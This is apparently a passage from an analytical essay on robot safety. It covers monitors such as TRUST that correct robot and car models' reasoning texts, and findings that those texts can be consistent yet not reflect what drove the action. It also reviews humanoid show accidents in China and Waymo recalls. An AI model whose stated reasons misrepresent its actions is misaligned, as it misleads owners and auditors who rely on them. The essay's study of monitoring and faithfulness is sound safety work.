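Karnik and colleagues got a more encouraging result from Alpamayo 1.5, a VLA that drives simulated cars. In one scene, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but the model generated text saying it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. With corrected text, the model planned to slow down and stop.

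A separately trained monitor called TRUST corrects the texts automatically. It uses the camera images and the unfinished text to estimate whether the finished text will be correct, and if not, it steers the driving model toward better words. With TRUST, the share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 drives where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, they fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

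On DeepThinkVLA, the same method raised the accuracy of statements about what the gripper held from 69.3% to 90.2%. Task success barely changed, going from 78.9% to 78.3%, as 68 failures became successes and 77 successes became failures. An auditor who read only the texts would have concluded that the robot had become much more reliable.

Another language model, Claude Opus 5, graded the texts for correctness. The improvement was smaller, from 67.8% to 79.5%, when GPT-5.6 Sol did the grading on a sample of 100 driving scenes.

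Text that influences a car's movement may not be the whole reason for it. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare the texts Alpamayo produced for 200 driving samples before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned better routes even when its text was no better or did not match the scene.

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, that checks whether the scene, the description, the justification, the decision and the movement agree, and used its scores as a reward. Consistency, as the critic measures it, improved by 4% over the best earlier method of aligning text and action, and the policy responded 1.6 times as strongly to altered, unusual scenes. But they prove only that a faithful text must be consistent, so a consistent text may still not describe the computation that produced the action.

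Their strictest definition of faithfulness requires that camera input affect the robot's movement only through the text. This is too strict for controlling an arm, because a short sentence can't capture details such as the angle of the wrist. A manufacturer could reasonably require it for a few decisions, such as whether to pour at all, and have fixed code carry out a written "stop".

### What a person gains from a reason

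None of these experiments measured whether a person trusted the robot more, noticed more of its mistakes or reached the stop button sooner, so they can't show that explanations make an owner safer. Foutter and colleagues' annotator judged only the texts, comparing them with each other and with an image of the scene.

Trinh and colleagues describe the closest evidence, an earlier experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues used people's feedback to rewrite a robot's reasoning once per run. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. The readable text clearly helped people correct the robot, but they knew that was their task, and the figures don't show how often someone would have noticed a mistake unprompted.

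A fluent explanation could also make supervision worse. An owner who hears "the area around the mug is clear" may stop looking at the mug. This is over-trust, which means relying on a machine more than its reliability deserves. A false explanation is especially likely to cause it because it answers the question that would have made the owner look. With DeepThinkVLA, an owner who believed every announced release would have been wrong more often than right when the fingers moved.

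Reading an explanation also takes time. An owner who reads for five seconds before pressing the stop button lets out five times as much hot water as one who presses it one second after a beep.

### Warnings without a reason

A failure detector gives only the beep, or stops the robot itself, as Zhang and colleagues' guard did in the tests described earlier.

The classifiers that Lei and colleagues used for steering also detect failures. Their average AUC was 0.88, which means that a random moment from a failing run gets a higher risk score than a random moment from a successful run 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each classifier covers one task and needs examples of failure on that task. To get examples of scalding, a robot maker would have to stage them with dummy hands.

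An AUC does not measure the false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold engineers set, or the lead time between the warning and the harm. Lei and colleagues labelled a run as failing from the moment the gripper left the region that successful runs had passed through. A classifier trained on those labels may recognise a failing run only after it has gone wrong, which would probably be too late to prevent a dropped kettle.

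TRUST flags a doubtful text before the movement starts. In driving, it caught 86.4% of the wrong texts and raised false alarms on 10.3% of the correct ones. For DeepThinkVLA, the figures were 83.6% and 13.4%.

Even at these rates, most of a monitor's alarms could be false. If the kettle robot wrote one text a second and 1% of its texts were wrong, a monitor with the DeepThinkVLA rates would raise an alarm about every seven seconds, and 94% of the alarms would be false. The owner would soon switch it off. A machine can respond to many more alarms than a person can, for instance by generating a new text, but on DeepThinkVLA better texts did not lead to better actions. The monitor is also slow. With TRUST's corrections, Alpamayo took about 2.3 seconds per decision on a data-centre processor. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 32 metres in that time.

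For an urgent stop, a plain detector therefore looks like a better tool than an explanation, provided its makers publish the detection rate, false alarms per hour and lead time together. If the detector stops the robot by itself, the owner doesn't need to understand anything.

### Explanations for repair

Supporters of explanations can accept all this and reply that rescue was never the main purpose. Explanations can help investigators, who have days to study a failure, and designers, who have months. A detector can show them that the robot fails whenever the basket moves, but not which part to change.

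The reply has some experimental support. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined the inside of the network to decide which parts to retrain. A VLA's language backbone contains attention heads, small units that combine information from different parts of the input. The researchers showed the model 20 demonstrations of a task and checked, for each head, whether moments that produced similar activity in it also called for similar movements. They then retrained only the 20 heads that did best on this test, out of 144, along with the layers attached to them.

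On a real arm, with 40 trials per task, π0 succeeded in an average of 69.5% of trials over five tasks when the researchers adapted only selected heads, compared with 53% when they adapted all of them. For π0.5, the averages were 68.5% and 61.5%, although adapting only selected heads gave slightly worse results at pressing a button. On the one task where the researchers compared selection methods, picking 20 heads a different way lowered success from 80% to 15%.

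Grant and colleagues' explanation of the soup robot's behavior also suggests a fix. If the movement generator links a task to a fixed place, a maker should record demonstrations with the basket in many places. More recordings with the basket in the same place should help little. Grant and colleagues found that using ten times as much fine-tuning data did not weaken this link, but they predict that more varied data would. A maker can test this in a week, which counts in the explanation's favor.

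These are successes for engineers with access to the weights. They are little evidence that an explanation on the robot's display protects its owner, but they are a reason to keep the activations, or enough data to recompute them, in the event recorder along with the text.

### An experiment to separate the two uses

Researchers could test rescue and repair on the same set of failures. In the rescue test, volunteers would supervise a kettle robot in a mock kitchen with a dummy hand, and the robot would sometimes begin a dangerous pour. One group of volunteers would get no warning. The other three groups would hear a warning sound at the same moment. One of these would hear only the sound, another would also get a true reason, and the third would also get a plausible but false one.

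The researchers would count the dangerous pours stopped and the harmless pours interrupted, and time how long each volunteer took to press the button. They should vary the lead time from one second to ten, because a reason that is useless at one second may help at ten. If the group given false reasons stopped fewer dangerous pours than the group that heard only the sound, that would show over-trust and mean that a bad explanation is worse than none. To reliably detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of dangerous pours stopped, the study would need about 150 people per group if each person saw one dangerous pour.

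To test whether explanations help with repair, the researchers would plant causes of failure, such as a masked camera, a badly trained policy or a filter with a missing rule, and give recordings of the failures to engineers who had not seen the trials. One group would get the ordinary log, another the log plus the robot's texts, and a third the log plus tools for probing and steering the network. The researchers would measure how often each group found the planted cause, how long it took, and whether its proposed repairs prevented failures in new scenes.

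If the robot's true reasons helped the engineers but not the volunteers, makers should record those reasons in the log and give the owner a detector and a stop button. If the reasons helped the volunteers only when given well in advance, the robot should explain itself before it picks up the kettle and stay silent while it pours.

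## What the accidents so far show

Researchers who plant a fault in a mock kitchen know what caused the accident, but investigators have to find the cause of a real one. The cause matters here because the four views address different kinds. An explanation from the robot comes too late if an operator presses the wrong button beside a child, and a better-trained operator may not be able to prevent a dangerous movement that the robot's model chooses by itself.

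The humanoid injuries that drew the most attention in 2026 happened at public shows in China. The published accounts mostly describe causes that predate learning agents, such as a misjudged distance, a routine that kept running and a missing barrier. None establishes that a learning agent chose the harmful movement.

### Accidents at robot shows

The worst of these injuries happened on 12 November 2025, but the press reported it only the following August. A kindergarten class was watching a humanoid robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province, when it moved forward and kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. According to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, a staff member was controlling the robot with a remote, and a museum official said the operator "did not properly judge the safe distance".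 China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) adds that the robot was made by the Chinese company Unitree, that the operator was still in training, and that the site had no barrier or warning line.

On 3 February 2026, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall ran into an elderly spectator in a Chengdu shopping mall and bruised them. China Newsweek reports that the robot suddenly left its preset path and moved toward the crowd. In The Asia Business Daily's *Falling and Colliding*, witnesses say the spectator collided with the robot while trying to dodge it. The published accounts don't identify the robot's maker or explain why it changed course.

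In March, a dancing humanoid robot hit a child in the face with its arm in Shaanxi province. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, places the accident in a shopping mall and says that the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine. Origo, a Hungarian news site relaying the Daily Mail, describes a Unitree robot on a stage that spun closer to the audience while the boy tried to get away. It is unclear from these reports whether someone was operating the robot by remote control.

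In April, a humanoid robot at a university sports event in Xi'an broke off its dance and pulled a student into a hug. She was unhurt. *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (OECD, 2026) describes the dance as programmed. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the supplier suspected drones at the venue had interfered with the robot's signals, while a university employee called it a malfunction of an AI program. Gao Huan, a researcher at Chongqing Normal University, thought it more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after it started behaving abnormally. A limit that works independently of the dance software would have helped under either explanation.

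### The kick in Xinjiang

In the best-known case, on 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, swung round and kicked a boy in the abdomen. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that children stood nearby without clear barriers. The boy was not seriously injured. His mother complained that staff reacted slowly, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. His parents later went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

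Accounts differ on how the robot was controlled. Futurism implies that someone was operating it remotely. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, describes the show as one of many where organisers program the moves in advance, and says the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. Both could be right, since an operator can start a stored kick by pressing a button. The AI Incident Database lists the cause as not established.

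In both accounts a person chose the kick, either when programming the show or while running it, so the accident is not evidence that a learning agent failed. Machine learning may still have been involved, because the software that balances such a robot may well be a learned network.

Better software might not have protected the boy. Suppose a spinning kick takes one second and the robot can't break it off without falling over. A child running at two metres per second covers two metres in that time. So before each kick, the robot would have to check that nobody was within two metres of the area its foot could reach. A fence at that distance is cheaper and easier to test than that check.

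Two cases from outside public shows are also ambiguous. In OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a G1 was copying a person's movements when it kicked an engineer, so the kick probably copied that person's leg movement. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Attacks Customer in Russian Electronics Store* (2026) describes a humanoid that kicked and punched a customer after being pushed. The robot may have been acting autonomously, running a stored routine or trying to regain its balance, and the summary is too short to tell which.

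A robot that moves on its own can also cause harm without a sophisticated learned policy. In an older case, *Incident 134* in the AI Incident Database, a guide robot in a Chinese shopping mall reportedly walked to an escalator by itself, fell, and knocked over passengers. Keeping the robot out of a fixed zone around the escalator would have prevented this, whatever software had chosen the route.

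### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide the only large record of learned systems operating among the public. Waymo's own analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. The company calculates that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have been, and in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

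Those figures imply about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo, or one every 1.5 million miles. Waymo made the comparison and has an interest in the result, but it is better supported than most company claims. Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind the figures has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data.

Waymo's safety record would still not satisfy functional safety engineers. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours, so an injury crash occurs about once every 73,000 hours. That rate would fall within PL a, the weakest performance level. The comparison is rough because Waymo's count includes crashes that other drivers caused, while a performance level measures failures of one safety function. But it shows that a machine can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still fall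 well short of the reliability that engineers require of an emergency stop.

Waymo's recall over flooded roads shows how one car's mistake can lead to a correction across a fleet. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied robotaxi drove onto an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, defines the defective system as the one in use before "operational changes" made that day. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim measure, according to Reuters' *Waymo to recall nearly 3,800 robotaxis over self-driving software issue* (2026). It was still working on a full remedy when NHTSA announced the recall in May.

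The company could therefore restrict where its cars drove before it knew how to improve their driving, which is the main advantage claimed for controlling deployment. NHTSA (2026) describes the fault as software that may let a car slow down and then drive into standing water. The slowing suggests that the software detected something unusual without triggering a stop. Zhang and colleagues' robot arms had a similar problem: their internal signals reflected a hazard, but the arms carried on.

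In a later recall, Waymo reported in June that 3,871 vehicles might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. On 16 June it began updating the software to detect and avoid these zones, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

Even these records don't show whether machine learning was at fault. The entry for the cause is blank in the flooded-road report, so outsiders can't tell whether a learned network misread the water, a map lacked the low point, or a hand-written rule made the car continue.

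### Why a road is a poor model of a kitchen

Waymo drives only on city roads that it has mapped beforehand, a limitation that analysts raised in Quartz's report. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) notes that Waymo also owns every car affected by an earlier recall over school buses. The company could therefore update all of them without waiting for customers, whereas the owner of a kettle robot may have left it offline for a month, which would delay an update.

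A car should touch nothing but the road, so a collision is easy to recognise and count, but a home robot has to touch cups, doors and sometimes people, so contact alone doesn't mean that something went wrong. Nisevic and Ge (2026), in *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, stress that people in hospitals are vulnerable and that there is little room for error. A patient on a drip can't jump aside as a pedestrian might, and a light bump could pull the drip out.

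On the road, researchers can also compare Waymo with human drivers, because they can estimate both crashes and miles driven. Hospitals record scalds, but nobody records how often people carry a kettle safely across a kitchen. A robot maker could therefore report its robot's accident rate and still be unable to tell customers whether using the robot is safer than carrying the kettle themselves.

### Causes and the safeguards that fit them

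The table below includes the five show accidents and the flooded-road recall. The last column lists safeguards that match each reported cause, but nobody has tested whether they would have worked.

| Accident | What directed the movement | Reported or likely cause | Matching safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, girl kicked | Operator with a remote | Misjudged distance | Barrier and operator training |
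| Chengdu, spectator knocked down | Preset path, by one account | Unknown | Barrier and automatic stop near people |
| Shaanxi, child hit by an arm | Dance routine; remote control unknown | Child within reach of a continuing dance | Barrier and automatic stop near people |
| Xi'an, student grabbed | Programmed dance | Possibly radio interference | Distance limit and safe response to a bad signal |
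| Urumqi, boy kicked | Stored routine, remote operator or both | Not established; no clear barrier | Barrier and a check for people before each kick |
| Waymo, flooded road | Driving software | Software let the car enter standing water | Weather limits, then a software update |

A fence would probably have prevented four of the five show accidents. It would not have suited the Xi'an show, where students performed with the robot, so the robot there needed its own limit on approaching people. These cases support Barez's call for protection outside the model. They also support controls on where organisers may use a robot and who may operate it.

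The show accidents are much weaker evidence against training a model to understand danger, because none of them involved a hazard like hot water, which a distance limit can miss. A recorder could have helped explain the accidents by showing investigators whether the Urumqi robot received a command just before the kick, and whether the Xi'an robot lost its signal.

### What the public registers leave out

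No public register appears to record robot injuries together with the software version and the mode of control. The OECD's monitor bases its entries on press articles and uses AI to write the summaries. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the Xiangyang kick to "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed the person with the remote control. A count of accidents caused by autonomous robots could therefore include operator mistakes if it relied on such entries.

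The AI Incident Database's entry on Urumqi is more cautious. It lists remote operation among the systems possibly involved and leaves the cause open. But it gives no software version either, so a reader can't check whether another robot with the same software has done the same thing. China's identity codes for humanoids would not solve this, because a robot's identity code stays the same after a software update.

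Since 2021, American rules for driverless cars have required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of impact, according to The Verge. Waymo (2025) publishes the federal report identifier for each crash in its data, so outsiders can compare the company's count with the government's.

That reporting system misses harm that doesn't involve a collision. A Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and The Verge notes that such events rarely appear in the required reports. If regulators copied the rule for cars and counted only contact, they would also miss a home robot that left boiling water within a toddler's reach.

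The number of injuries at robot shows is uncertain. The Xiangyang accident took nine months to reach the national press, while a video made the Urumqi kick famous within days. No one publishes the number of performances either, so we can't calculate an accident rate from the reported cases. China Newsweek cites an estimate that China's robot rental market will grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows grew as fast and each show stayed equally risky, injuries would rise tenfold. Experts quoted by the magazine want accident reporting and safety assessments for robots in public places.

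### How little time learned humanoids have spent near people

No injury has been confirmed as the result of a decision made by a humanoid robot with a learned controller, but this is weak evidence of safety because few such robots have worked close to the public. Nisevic and Ge put worldwide humanoid installations at about 16,000 in 2025, but that figure does not show how many of the robots choose their own actions or how many hours they spend near people. Many industrial deployments are only starting. IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) reports that the British company Humanoid plans to install 1,000 to 2,000 robots at the manufacturer Schaeffler's sites by 2032, with the first due in Germany between late 2026 and mid-2027.

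Suppose 20 humanoid robots running learned software each worked beside people for 2,000 hours in a year and injured nobody. Those 40,000 hours would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the injury rate was below about one in 13,000 hours. A claim of less than one injury in a million hours would need three million injury-free hours, which would take the 20 robots 75 years. A fleet of 16,000 could do it in about five weeks, if all of them worked beside people and ran the same version of the software, and if injuries were reliably recorded.
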